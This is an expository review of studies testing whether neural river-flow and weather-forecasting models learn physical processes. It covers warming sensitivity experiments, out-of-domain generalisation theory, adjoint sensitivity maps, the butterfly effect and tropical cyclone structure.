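Here $T$ is the air temperature in °C, $D$ is the number of daylight hours and $e_s$ is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air. $\Delta$ is the rate at which $e_s$ rises with temperature, $\gamma$ is nearly constant, $R_n$ is the net radiation reaching the ground and $\lambda$ is the energy needed to evaporate a millimetre of water. Hamon PET depends only on temperature and day length. Priestley-Taylor PET depends mostly on radiation, and temperature only changes the fraction of that energy that goes into evaporation.

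With the constants 1.2 and 1.1, the two methods agree closely in the historical climate but diverge as the air warms. Warming from 10 °C to 14 °C raises Hamon PET by about 28%, but raises the temperature term in the Priestley-Taylor formula by only about 10%. Earlier research found that temperature-based methods exaggerate the drying effect of warming because radiation does not rise in step with temperature. A sound river model should therefore predict much less water loss under warming when given Priestley-Taylor PET instead of Hamon PET.

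Wi and Steinschneider applied this test to 212 catchments that drain into the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River, using three process-based models and three neural ones: an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving MC-LSTM, and the MC-LSTM-PET, which caps evaporation at PET. They trained each model once with Hamon PET and once with Priestley-Taylor PET. They then added 4 °C to every day's temperature, recalculated PET and kept the other weather inputs at their historical values.

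Their paper cites the finding by Lees and colleagues that the memory cells of an LSTM follow soil moisture and snow, and suggests that such networks could make physically plausible predictions in a new climate. The three networks also did well on recorded flow. In catchments left out of training, each had a median Kling-Gupta efficiency above 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for process-based models with parameters borrowed from a nearby river.

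With Hamon PET, all six models predicted similar declines, with median losses of 17% to 25% of average flow. With Priestley-Taylor PET, the process-based models predicted losses of only 6% to 9%. The LSTM still predicted a 20% loss, with nearly the same distribution across catchments as before. Although PET was an input in both cases, the LSTM's forecast evidently depended much more on temperature. The change of PET also had little effect on the MC-LSTM, which predicted a smaller loss than the process-based models with Hamon PET and a larger one with Priestley-Taylor PET. Only the MC-LSTM-PET responded like the process-based models in both cases.

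The process-based models' equations tie evaporation to PET, so these models were bound to lose less water when PET rose less. The limit in the MC-LSTM-PET has a similar effect. Their results are therefore not independent evidence against the LSTM, and the case against it depends on separate evidence that the Priestley-Taylor figures are closer to the truth. That evidence seems good, because the Hamon formula does not account for changes in the strength of sunlight.

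#### Warm places and warmer years

Training an LSTM on a wider range of climates did not reduce the loss of flow it predicted under warming. The regional LSTM's Great Lakes catchments lie between about 40° and 50° north, and none is as warm as some of them would be after 4 °C of warming. This could have explained its predictions, so Wi and Steinschneider repeated the experiment with a national LSTM, trained on 531 catchments that reach as far south as 26°. That network could in principle learn from southern rivers how northern rivers would behave in a hotter climate. In 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin, the flow it predicted fell by a median of 25%, more than with the regional network.

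To find out why, they compared all pairs of catchments, among the 531, whose average precipitation differed by no more than 1%. A catchment 4 °C warmer than its partner had about 20% less flow on average and about 20% more PET. But it also received about 9% more sunlight. With sunlight held fixed, 4 °C of warming would raise PET by only 9% to 14%.

The national LSTM seems to have learned that warmer places in the United States have less water in their rivers, and to have applied this to places that become warmer. The pattern exists partly because warmer places are sunnier, but a catchment that warms by 4 °C need not receive more sunlight. The network received sunlight as a separate input and could have learned the two effects separately, but daily temperature and sunlight have a median correlation of 0.85 in these catchments. Wi and Steinschneider offer this explanation as a possibility.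 It fits the size of the error fairly well, though a loss of 25% is somewhat larger than the 20% expected from comparing warmer and cooler places.

This result weakens the argument that a rule shared by hundreds of catchments is probably the real process. The national network was trained on many more climates than the British one, but its shared rule still combined two causes that occur together across a whole continent. A more varied training set helps only if it includes enough places where the two causes don't occur together, such as cold, sunny plateaus and warm, cloudy coasts, to affect the fit.

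The extra variety did help with the timing of flow in snowy catchments, where warming should bring forward the date by which half of the year's flow has passed. The process-based models moved that date earlier by 0 to 60 days. The median shift in the Great Lakes networks was about a week smaller than in the process-based models, and the national LSTM's shift was closer to theirs. The national LSTM therefore gave a fairly believable response for snow but a poor one for evaporation, and a probe that found the snowpack in its memory would have been a good guide only to the snow response.

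Some of a catchment's "fixed" attributes, such as its average temperature and aridity, would change with the climate, so forecasters also have to decide whether to update them. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these as well, the three Great Lakes networks predicted more flow rather than less in 15% to 40% of the catchments, while the national LSTM was stable. In HydroTuring, updating the attributes improved the flood-forecasting LSTM by strengthening its response to warming. Whether updating them is safe probably depends on how wide a range of attributes the network was trained on.

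### A test signal that never occurs in nature

In a review that the journal published, Daniel Klotz questioned what such an experiment can show. He had worked with Kratzert on predicting rivers that supplied no training data. Klotz praised the study and recommended publishing it, but he objected that Wi and Steinschneider judged whether a response was physically plausible by using a "physically implausible" signal. No catchment has ever warmed by exactly 4 °C every day while its wind, sunlight, humidity and rain stayed the same. Statistical learning relies on new data resembling the training data, and this experiment deliberately removes that resemblance. Klotz wrote that his group had never run such tests because it already knew that these networks cannot handle arbitrary changes in how their inputs vary together without modification to the networks.

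Klotz also rejected an earlier draft's claim that plausible predictions in a new climate followed from the probes finding soil moisture and snow in the memory cells. He replied that a model can be physically plausible on data left out of training and still become implausible when conditions shift. In *Response to Reviewers*, Wi and Steinschneider changed the wording to "a potential implication" and reframed the study as a sensitivity analysis instead of a projection of climate change.

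Klotz's objection to the sentence seems clearly right, and the paper's own results support it. His objection to the test signal is harder to assess. It weakens the claim that the LSTM would predict 20% less flow in a river if the climate really warmed by 4 °C, because humidity and cloud would change too, and the network might respond differently to all the changes together. But real warming would also alter the relation between temperature and sunlight, though less completely than the experiment did. A forecaster who knows that a network cannot separate the two has a good reason not to use it to predict flow in a warmer climate, whether or not anyone should have expected it to pass the test. Klotz himself was impressed that networks with only a few added constraints could already do well in such a test.

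A second reviewer, Shijie Jiang, objected to the emphasis on PET in a region where snowmelt matters, and to calling a uniform rise in temperature "climate change". Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which the experiment did not account for in the Great Lakes models. For the national LSTM, Wi and Steinschneider raised the humidity input along with the temperature, and the model's error was at least as large. This is some evidence that the error does not come only from an impossible combination of inputs, although they kept sunlight fixed.

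The underlying difficulty in this exchange is that nobody has measured a river in the climate of 2080. Process-based models are a poor substitute for those measurements, because models that match the past equally well can make very different predictions for a warmer future. In the Great Lakes experiment, the models differed on whether low flows would rise or fall, so low flows could not be used to test the networks. Wi and Steinschneider explain in their reply that they focused on average water loss because it was one of the few responses whose expected size they could defend.

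They suggest that future tests should take their weather from climate models, in which temperature, humidity and radiation change together. This would answer Klotz but make the result harder to judge, because an expert can more easily say what 4 °C of warming alone should do to a river than what a whole new climate should do. A researcher could also train a network on a river's cooler years and test it on the warmer ones, for which measurements exist. This check is useful, but hot years are usually sunny too, so a network that confuses temperature with sunlight could easily pass it.

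### Floods that engineers design for

Average flow matters for water supply and lake levels, but engineers who build bridges and dams need to know the size of a rare flood, called the design flood. In January 2026, Sandeep Poudel of Steinschneider's laboratory at Cornell University and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of Hydrology* of how well models can project such floods. According to *AI sharpens flood forecasts* (2026), they ran six flood models on 1,000 years of simulated climate data. The models that used AI outperformed the physics-only models, and hybrids of the two showed promise, but every approach struggled in the future climate.

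This is a better result for neural networks than the Great Lakes experiment, which came from the same laboratory. The two results are compatible because a two-day storm leaves little time for evaporation, so a network that misjudges evaporation over a year may still predict floods well. The evidence on very large floods is mixed. The flood-forecasting LSTM in HydroTuring turned far too little of an invented tenfold storm into runoff, but in the experiment by Frame and colleagues, an LSTM did better than the Sacramento model on real floods rarer than those in its training years.

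Poudel and colleagues also found that estimates for a whole region were much more reliable than estimates for a single site. We would expect this if much of the error differs from river to river, since such errors partly cancel in an average. Averaging would not remove an error that all the rivers share, like the confusion of warmth with sunlight. Floods in a future climate also have no gauge records, so a score for that period has to rely on floods simulated by another model, which limits what any ranking can show.

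In ENN's *AI Improves Flood Projections Under Climate Change*, Poudel explains that modellers check their models against past observations to make sure they work in historical conditions. This check doesn't show whether a model, process-based or neural, will work in a different climate. Smart Water Magazine's *AI enhances flood risk projections* quotes Poudel as saying that the models and data that engineers now use to design roads and bridges "are not good enough". The team advises adding AI to the existing methods and planning around broad regional changes, though a regional estimate is only a starting point for choosing the height of one bridge.

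### Weather forecasts for 1955 and 2049

Weather models allow a more realistic version of the warming experiment, because a climate simulation can supply every input at once. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested three neural models trained on weather since 1979: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, the neural model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They started a ten-day forecast from every day of three years. They used 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, to represent the pre-industrial climate, and 2023 to represent the present. For the future, they used 2049 from a detailed physics-based simulation, which was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

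All three models forecast skilfully in all three years. Their errors in air temperature near the ground were somewhat larger in 1955 than in 2023, and about the same in 2049. Rackow and colleagues call this skill "astonishing" and take it as a sign that the atmospheric motions that shape weather over a few days do not change fundamentally in a warmer world.

Some of the skill in 2049 may come from the models' familiarity with the system that produced the simulation. That system is a version of the European Centre's physics-based forecasting model, and both AIFS and GraphCast had received extra training on data from the Centre's model. During the first two days of the forecasts, AIFS was even more accurate in 2049 than in 2023. Rackow and colleagues suggest that it may have been reproducing the behavior of a model whose data it was trained on. A simulation from another institute would be a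 fairer test of skill in an unfamiliar climate, and they propose trying several.

The forecasts have a weakness that shows in their average temperature but mostly not in their error scores. The table compares the approximate change in the forecasts' global average temperature over ten days with the change in the reference data.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 °C | Near 0 | −0.4 °C |
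| GraphCast | +0.3 °C | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 °C | −0.3 °C | −0.7 °C |

AIFS warmed the cold year and cooled the warm one, drifting both times towards the climate of its training data. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, but it cooled by an extra 0.4 °C in 2049. That is small compared with the usual error of a ten-day forecast, but it means the model lost about a quarter of the 1.5 °C of warming between 2023 and 2049 in ten days. If the drift continued, it would be a serious problem for anyone running such a model for months to study the climate.

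GraphCast looks best in the table because two errors cancelled in its global average. In 2049 it cooled the land in much the same pattern as the other two models, but it also strongly warmed the tropical oceans. Over land, the drift of all three models resembled the map of warming between 2023 and 2049, and was strongest where the future differed most from the present. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned the normal temperature for each place and nudged their forecasts towards it. In the recorded climate, this adjustment would improve the forecasts.

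All three models' forecasts cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its ice by 2049. The models receive no data on sea ice, and Rackow and colleagues attribute the cooling to a drift towards the temperatures that were normal when ice covered more of the sea. MacMillan and Ouellette had found a feature in GraphCast that rises and falls with the extent of Antarctic ice. If that feature represented the actual ice cover, GraphCast might have responded to the loss of ice. Its forecasts look more like those of a model that has learned where ice normally lies at each time of year. Nobody has checked how the feature behaves on the 2049 data, though the experiment would be simple and informative.

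The 2049 test avoids Klotz's objection because the simulation changed temperature, humidity and wind together. It is also an easier task than the river models' task. A ten-day forecast starts from a complete description of the warmer atmosphere and projects it only ten days ahead. A river model has to infer from a year of weather how much water is left in the ground, so a small daily error in evaporation can build up over the year.

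Averages over a whole year and the whole globe are also weak evidence about the worst storms. Rackow and colleagues cite earlier evidence that neural models forecast some rare extremes well, including tropical cyclones. But a rare event can still closely resemble others in 40 years of training data, so this doesn't establish how a model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in that data. GraphCast tends to underestimate rapid intensification, and *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* presents evidence from ten models on record-breaking extremes. Both are reasons to expect forecasts that are too weak.

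### Conditions that a longer record does not supply

One explanation for these failures is that the record is too short. Li and colleagues' calculation seems to support this, since 40 years of daily data (14,610 days) cover at most 1.5% of a million combinations of conditions. But the percentage depends heavily on how many quantities one counts. Six quantities, each divided into ten bands, give the million combinations. Five give 100,000, of which the record could include at most 15%. Four give 10,000, and the record is long enough to include them all.

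The two-model example shows why the variety of conditions in a record often matters more than its length. Dividing temperature and PET into ten bands each gives 100 combinations, but if PET always follows temperature, the record covers only about ten of them. Even a thousand years of such data could not distinguish A from B, while a few cool, sunny days or warm, overcast ones might.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study the problem mathematically for systems whose state changes according to a fixed rule, $\dot{x} = f(x)$. A learning method estimates $f$ from some of the paths that the state takes. Many such systems have more than one attractor, a state or cycle in which they eventually settle. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. For example, a ball rolling in a landscape with two hollows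 comes to rest in one or the other depending on where it starts.

They prove a negative result for methods that assume only that $f$ is smooth. If the training paths all lie in some of the basins, and no single path through the others comes close to every point there, then infinitely many rules reproduce the sampled basins perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount in the rest. Similarly, someone who has watched the ball only in the left hollow, for however long, could redraw the right hollow in endless ways, or fill it in, without contradicting any observation.

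The team confirmed this with the Duffing oscillator, an equation for motion between two such basins. They trained each of three leading kinds of neural model 50 times on four paths from one basin. The models followed the training paths closely, but all three kinds failed to reproduce the other basin properly. Networks of the same design learned both basins when trained on data from both, so they had the capacity to represent the whole system.

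In a further, more troubling experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already reproduced both basins and trained each of them further, 20 times over, on paths from one basin only. The error in that basin stayed about the same, but the error in the other grew about twentyfold. Training moved the networks away from the correct solution because nothing in the remaining data constrained their behavior in the other basin. They found the same kind of problem in a larger, chaotic model of the atmosphere. Developers who fine-tune a general network on recent data from one region might therefore erase what it had learned about other conditions, and its scores in that region would not show the loss.

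Part of the problem exists before training. When Göring and colleagues initialised one common type of network with the usual settings, every network they examined started with a single resting point. They describe this as a bias towards simplicity. The same bias helps networks on ordinary test data, but here the simplest rule that fits is wrong because the real system is more complicated than the part the data cover.

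#### Knowing the right terms

Göring and colleagues also prove that if the researcher knows a list of terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, whose weighted sum gives the true rule, a single path is normally enough to determine the weights. The learned rule is then correct everywhere, including in basins that supplied no data. This supports building known processes into a model, but only if the knowledge is right. When the team left the cubic term out of the list for the Duffing oscillator, the method recovered the rule only near the training data, at best.

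One path is not enough, however, if some weighted sum of the listed terms equals zero all along it. In one of the team's own cases, a system with an inner and an outer cycle, the method recovered the true rule from a path that included the inner cycle but not from the outer cycle, whose points satisfy such an equation. The invented river record in the two-model example has the same problem, because $p - 0.1\tau = 0$ on every recorded day. Models A and B differ by $0.8(p - 0.1\tau)$, so they agree on all of those days. Even a hydrologist who knew that water loss was a weighted sum of PET and temperature could not find the weights from this record.

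Göring and colleagues' remedy for this exception is to narrow the candidate solutions until only one remains. For the river, that means deciding in advance that evaporation responds to PET and ruling out temperature. This decision has to come from physics, since the record contains no evidence for it. The MC-LSTM-PET has a looser restriction of this kind, and its success in the Great Lakes experiment illustrates how much one correct restriction can help.

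The negative theorem applies to systems with several basins of attraction when there are no data from some of them, so it does not prove that river-forecasting networks must fail in a warmer climate. Göring and colleagues say that for a system with only one attractor, the problem reduces to ordinary generalisation, which current methods do well. Many catchments probably resemble this simpler case, because a wet start and a dry start lead to much the same flow after a few years of the same weather. The theorem would become relevant if a long drought could leave a catchment in a state that ordinary rain did not reverse.

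Warming also changes the weather that drives a catchment, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed rule and new starting points. The theorem is more likely to apply to the oceans and atmosphere, since Göring and colleagues count the climate among the systems that probably have several attractors. For rivers, the closer mathematical parallel is the exception to their positive result, where a relation between the inputs makes two different rules indistinguishable. Hydrologists can look for such relations before training a network by checking which inputs have always moved together and which of those are likely to stop doing so in a warmer climate.

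## Does passing one physical test predict passing others?

Passing one physical test may not predict passing others, so there may be no single answer to whether a neural weather model "has learned the physics". Among river models, networks that closed the water budget exactly still failed other tests in HydroTuring. Weather models are a better case to examine, because several groups have tested the same few models on very different kinds of atmospheric behaviour.

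### Four disturbances in an average atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classical experiments on Pangu-Weather, expecting it to do badly. Physics limits how fast a local disturbance spreads through the atmosphere, but nothing in Pangu-Weather's training prevents a change over Indonesia from altering the weather in Europe one step later. They therefore predicted an immediate global response.

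They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Pangu-Weather would drift away from this state by itself, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big(N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big) + f$$

Here $N$ is one step of the network, $\bar{x}$ is the average state and $f$ is any added steady forcing. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at $\bar{x}$, so any change comes from the disturbance.

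One experiment with Pangu-Weather heated the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. Theory predicts that low-level winds will converge along the equator near the heating, with a rotating circulation on each side of the equator at the western end of the heated area. It also predicts a chain of high and low pressure that slowly extends into the middle latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced both, and the chain was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as expected.

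To simulate a winter storm, they placed a trough of low pressure high above the western Pacific. As expected, a surface cyclone formed to its east and ended up beneath it as the storm matured over four days. Smaller storms resembling polar lows also appeared upstream. When they repeated the experiment with average summer air, the cyclone was much weaker and the smaller storms did not appear.

The third disturbance was a deliberately unnatural one that lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 m in one area and left the wind and temperature unchanged. Air should flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it over several hours until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the wind blew inward at about 5 m/s after one hour and ran nearly parallel to the height contours after six. On the equator, the wind turned more slowly, which is also correct. The snapshots at one, three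 and six hours seem to come from three separately trained networks, which makes their orderly sequence more impressive.

Finally, the researchers put weak lows of varying strength in the subtropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, and deeper ones quickly became hurricanes that moved north-west. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a low that had intensified in the earlier test decayed instead. Theory predicts that a low needs both moisture and enough initial strength to intensify.

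Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics, at least for these experiments. A network that only replayed past weather probably could not have passed them all. But they derived the winter trough and the Atlantic lows statistically from ERA5, so those disturbances had typical shapes even though the background did not. The steady heating and the unbalanced low are stronger evidence. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published descriptions, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model, and they claim only qualitative agreement. None of the four disturbances was smaller than an ordinary weather system.

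### Tracing a storm's winds back to their sources

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. A meteorologist might ask which small changes to the atmosphere on 26 February would have strengthened its winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. If $J$ is the average kinetic energy of those winds and $x_0$ lists every number in the starting state, the answer is the gradient of $J$:

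$$J(x_0 + \delta) \approx J(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{0,i}}\,\delta_i$$

Measuring each term directly would require rerunning the forecast once for each of the millions of numbers in the starting state. An adjoint is a companion to a forecasting model that computes all the terms in a single backward calculation, starting from $J$ and working back through a linearised version of each forecast step. Writing an adjoint for a physics-based model takes a lot of work, especially for clouds and rain.

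A neural network does not need a separate adjoint. Training already uses backpropagation to find how the error changes with each weight, and the same procedure can find how $J$ changes with each input. Higgs (2026) describes this as an adjoint-style calculation applied to a network. For a model with six-hour steps, a 36-hour forecast gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_6}\,\frac{\partial x_6}{\partial x_5}\cdots\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_0}$$

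Mamalakis and colleagues found that slopes like these are a poor guide to how much each input contributed to an output. That isn't a problem here, because the adjoint's map also consists of slopes.

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) made such maps for Xynthia with a neural model called SFNO. They compared them with maps from a physics-based adjoint, which two of them had helped publish in 2014. Both sets of maps showed a narrow band of moist air west of Portugal where more moisture would have strengthened the storm. The temperature and wind maps also had very similar shapes. Changing the starting state along the gradient, by amounts within normal measurement error, strengthened the winds over the bay, and the opposite change weakened them by about as much.

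SFNO's maps also differed from the adjoint's. They were coarser, despite SFNO's finer grid, and their peaks were generally lower. They showed some influence from the upper atmosphere that the team could not explain physically and suspects is spurious. SFNO also relied heavily on geopotential (the height of the pressure surfaces), and the changes that strengthened its winds altered the surface pressure less than in the physics-based model. So SFNO's links between variables were less consistent than you would expect from its maps of any one variable.

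Storm Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but Baño-Medina and colleagues consider this unimportant because it appeared in only 0.01% of the samples. That seems reasonable, since the training data contained no gradients for the network to memorise. A more serious limitation is that they compared the maps by eye, for one storm, and the models used different variables and starting data.

### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate sensitivities

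Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed those differences by using a simple fluid heated from below. They trained four kinds of network on the same 50 simulations, with the same measure of error, and calculated the correct gradient $g$ with an adjoint of the equations that had generated the data. They scored each network's gradient $\hat{g}$ by its relative error and by its cosine similarity to the correct one:

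$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\langle \hat{g}, g \rangle}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average $E$ (0 is perfect) | Average $C$ (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | About 0.3 |

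All four models forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But three of their four gradients were less accurate than a map of zeros, which would score $E = 1$. The Swin Transformer came second at forecasting but had one of the two worst gradients. The order changed again on a third measure, the total heat that the fluid carries, where AFNO eventually overtook the Swin Transformer.

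Training compares forecasts with data, so two networks can make nearly the same forecasts from the states in the data but respond differently to small changes in those states. Chen and colleagues suspect that the architecture determines which response a network learns, but they have not tested this. SFNO belongs to the same family of designs as FNO and AFNO, so its good result on Xynthia is somewhat surprising. Perhaps it learned more from 37 years of real weather than the small networks did from 50 simulations, or perhaps comparison by eye is too lenient a test.

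Most real systems have no matching adjoint, so Chen and colleagues also tried indirect checks on a network that forecasts El Niño. Its gradients were similar across 11 events, fitted accepted theories and correctly predicted how the network would respond to larger changes. But that last check only confirms that a gradient describes the network, and the Swin Transformer's gradient passed it without describing the fluid correctly.

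### Disturbances a thousand times smaller

Pangu-Weather's success with large disturbances did not extend to tiny ones. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran it several times from slightly different starting states and did the same with ICON, a physics-based model. They used the summed variance of the two horizontal wind components, $\mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$, to measure how far the runs diverged.

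When the starting states differed by as much as forecasters' current uncertainty, the differences grew at a similar rate in ICON and Pangu-Weather after the first day. Selz and Craig then made the starting differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON, these smaller differences grew explosively for the first few hours, mainly in areas of storms and rain. In Pangu-Weather, their variance only about tripled in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Yet the two models' wind forecasts were about equally accurate.

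The slow growth matters because of what it implies about the limits of forecasting. If the variance $E$ always grows at the same rate $r$, a forecast becomes useless when $E$ reaches some threshold $E^*$, after a time

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{E^*}{E_0}$$

With Pangu-Weather's rate of about 2.2 per day, making the starting errors a thousand times smaller cuts $E_0$ by a factor of a million and adds about six days. Each further thousandfold reduction adds about six more, without limit. In ICON, smaller errors grow faster, so each reduction adds less time than the one before.

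#### Six signs of the butterfly effect

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig checked six AI models for six signs of the butterfly effect, because a model might show a limit to prediction for the wrong reason. The results fell into two groups, depending on whether the calculation produced numerical noise.

| Sign | ICON | AI runs without noise | AI runs with noise |
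|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth at first | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
| Growth mainly where rain falls | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes | No | Varies |
| Growth begins at small scales | Yes | No | Partly, from noise |
| Air spreading out or converging causes most growth | Yes | No | No |
| Limit to prediction | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

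Pangu-Weather and Aurora produced no such noise. GraphCast did, but the noise grew fairly evenly around the globe instead of following the rain. Checking only the early growth and the limit of about 15 days would have made GraphCast seem to reproduce the butterfly effect.

Much of the fast growth was an artifact of the hardware. AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) at reduced numerical precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny disturbances under study. When Selz and Craig ran two of the models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors (CPUs), the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast, it became weaker.

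NeuralGCM's failure is the most surprising because the model calculates large-scale air motion with conventional equations and uses a network only for processes such as clouds. These equations did not help here because the missing growth starts in the processes the network handles.

#### Blaming the training data

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. The models learn from reconstructions of past weather, whose errors are as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. Two real states that differ by a thousandth of that amount would be indistinguishable in such data, so a network cannot learn how they diverge.

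In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the data, but they point to missing small, fast processes rather than errors. They trained networks on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only coarse data on the slow variables missed the butterfly effect. When the data included every variable at every time step, networks of the same design reproduced something much like it. These data had no measurement errors, so missing detail is enough to cause the failure, though errors in real reconstructions may contribute too.

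The networks with complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than those with coarse data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse data help because a network can learn the average effect of small processes without learning how quickly errors in those processes grow. If so, the models fail this physical test partly for the same reason that they forecast well.

Their evidence from Pangu-Weather is less clear. The version with 24-hour steps forecast skilfully for 9.3 days and the one with one-hour steps for only 2.0, while tiny disturbances grew much faster in the one-hour version. But a nine-day forecast takes 216 one-hour steps and only nine 24-hour ones, so errors have many more chances to accumulate in the one-hour version. Disturbances in that version also did not necessarily grow fastest where it rained, and it produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

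Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another physical failure when they trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Solving the atmosphere's equations backwards should be practically impossible, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet their network for real weather predicted the past skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future.

### Tropical cyclones seen from outside and inside

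A tropical cyclone involves many scales, from the winds that steer it across an ocean to the wall of cloud around its eye. *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) compared forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet with observations in every tropical ocean basin. The forecast positions were off by less than 200 km on average after four days. The forecast storms also had the right broad structure, with warm air in the core and air flowing in near the surface. But all four models consistently underestimated the strongest winds.

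Yanmo Weng and Avantika Gori examined the winds that Pangu-Weather and Aurora forecast for about 200 storms outside their training data. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that the forecast tracks were again good, but the storms' inner cores were too large. Near the centre, the forecast winds often failed to satisfy gradient wind balance, the relation between wind and pressure that MacMillan and Ouellette checked after altering a cyclone feature in GraphCast.

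Sahu and colleagues say that the models keep different physical fields consistent with each other, which seems to contradict Weng and Gori. The most likely explanation is that a forecast storm can have a plausible overall structure and still violate an exact equation near its eye.

Pangu-Weather's results are especially instructive because the model had moved towards a very similar balance in Hakim and Masanam's experiment with the unbalanced low. In gradient wind balance, the force from the slope of the pressure surface equals a curvature term, $v^2/r$, plus a rotation term, $fv$. For a 20 m/s wind 1,000 km from the centre of a low at 40° north, the curvature term is about a fifth of the rotation term. For a 50 m/s wind 50 km from the eye of a hurricane at 20° north, it is about 20 times the rotation term. A network could therefore learn the balance that holds across most of the map and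 still get the balance near the eye wrong.

Some failures are easy to correct without changing the model itself. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, added a simple correction to the European Centre's AIFS model that made its forecasts of cyclone wind speed and central pressure competitive with the best operational ones, even for storms that intensified rapidly. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a different approach, in which developers also train the model directly on records of past cyclones. Correcting the maximum wind is useful for warnings, but it doesn't make the simulated winds around the eye consistent with the pressure.

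### What training rewards

Which tests a model passes depends mostly on what reduces its training error. That error is averaged over the whole globe, so misplacing a Pacific trough, which affects thousands of grid points at once, raises it a lot. To keep the error low, a network has to move such systems correctly, which requires roughly the right relation between wind, pressure and temperature at those scales.

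The core of a hurricane covers only a few points on a quarter-degree grid, and on most days there are few hurricanes or none, so errors there hardly change the average. Storms in ERA5 are also too weak, so a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still fail a comparison with real wind speeds. When a network cannot predict exactly where a sharp feature will be, it can often reduce its expected error by predicting a smoother one, which probably helps explain the oversized cores.

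Tiny disturbances affect the training error even less. A difference a thousand times smaller than the usual uncertainty adds a thousandth as much absolute error, or a millionth as much squared error, so letting it fade for one step barely raises a network's training error. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues' networks learned fast growth under an ordinary squared error when the data contained it, so the measure of error cannot be the whole explanation.

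Passing one physical test therefore predicts passing some others. A model that moves winter storms correctly will probably also spread ordinary forecast errors realistically, because both depend on the same large-scale motions. Pangu-Weather did both. Moving winter storms correctly is much weaker evidence of how a model will handle the eye of a hurricane or a disturbance too small to measure. This pattern rests on only a handful of models, and Chen and colleagues show that networks trained on the same data can differ greatly at a single scale. None of these tests covers a warmer climate, where Pangu-Weather's forecasts drifted towards the cooler conditions of the past.

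### Fit for one use and not another

The missing butterfly effect probably does little harm to a forecast of next week's weather. Selz and Craig estimate that the fast growth of tiny errors would start to dominate only if forecasters cut their uncertainty to about a tenth of its present level. They allow for exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America, after which forecasts for Europe sometimes fail.

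Hakim and Masanam suggest using Pangu-Weather to try out many ideas about the atmosphere quickly, then testing the promising ones in a physics-based model. Their experiments support that use for large weather systems. Pangu-Weather can also take much less computing time. Each of Selz and Craig's 2023 experiments with it took 16 processor-core hours, while the one with high-resolution ICON took 1.3 million.

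Baño-Medina's institute, the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E), hopes to use neural sensitivity maps to plan research flights into atmospheric rivers. CW3E's *Publication Notice* (2025) also mentions using them to generate large sets of forecasts for extreme events. The Xynthia result gives some support to using the maps for flight planning, because a slightly blurred map would still send the aircraft to roughly the right place. It gives less support to using the gradients to correct a forecast's starting state, because that depends on their size as well as their pattern.

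Estimates of wind damage and storm surge depend on a cyclone's whole wind field, so Weng and Gori's results are a better guide than a good track forecast to whether a model is suited to making those estimates.

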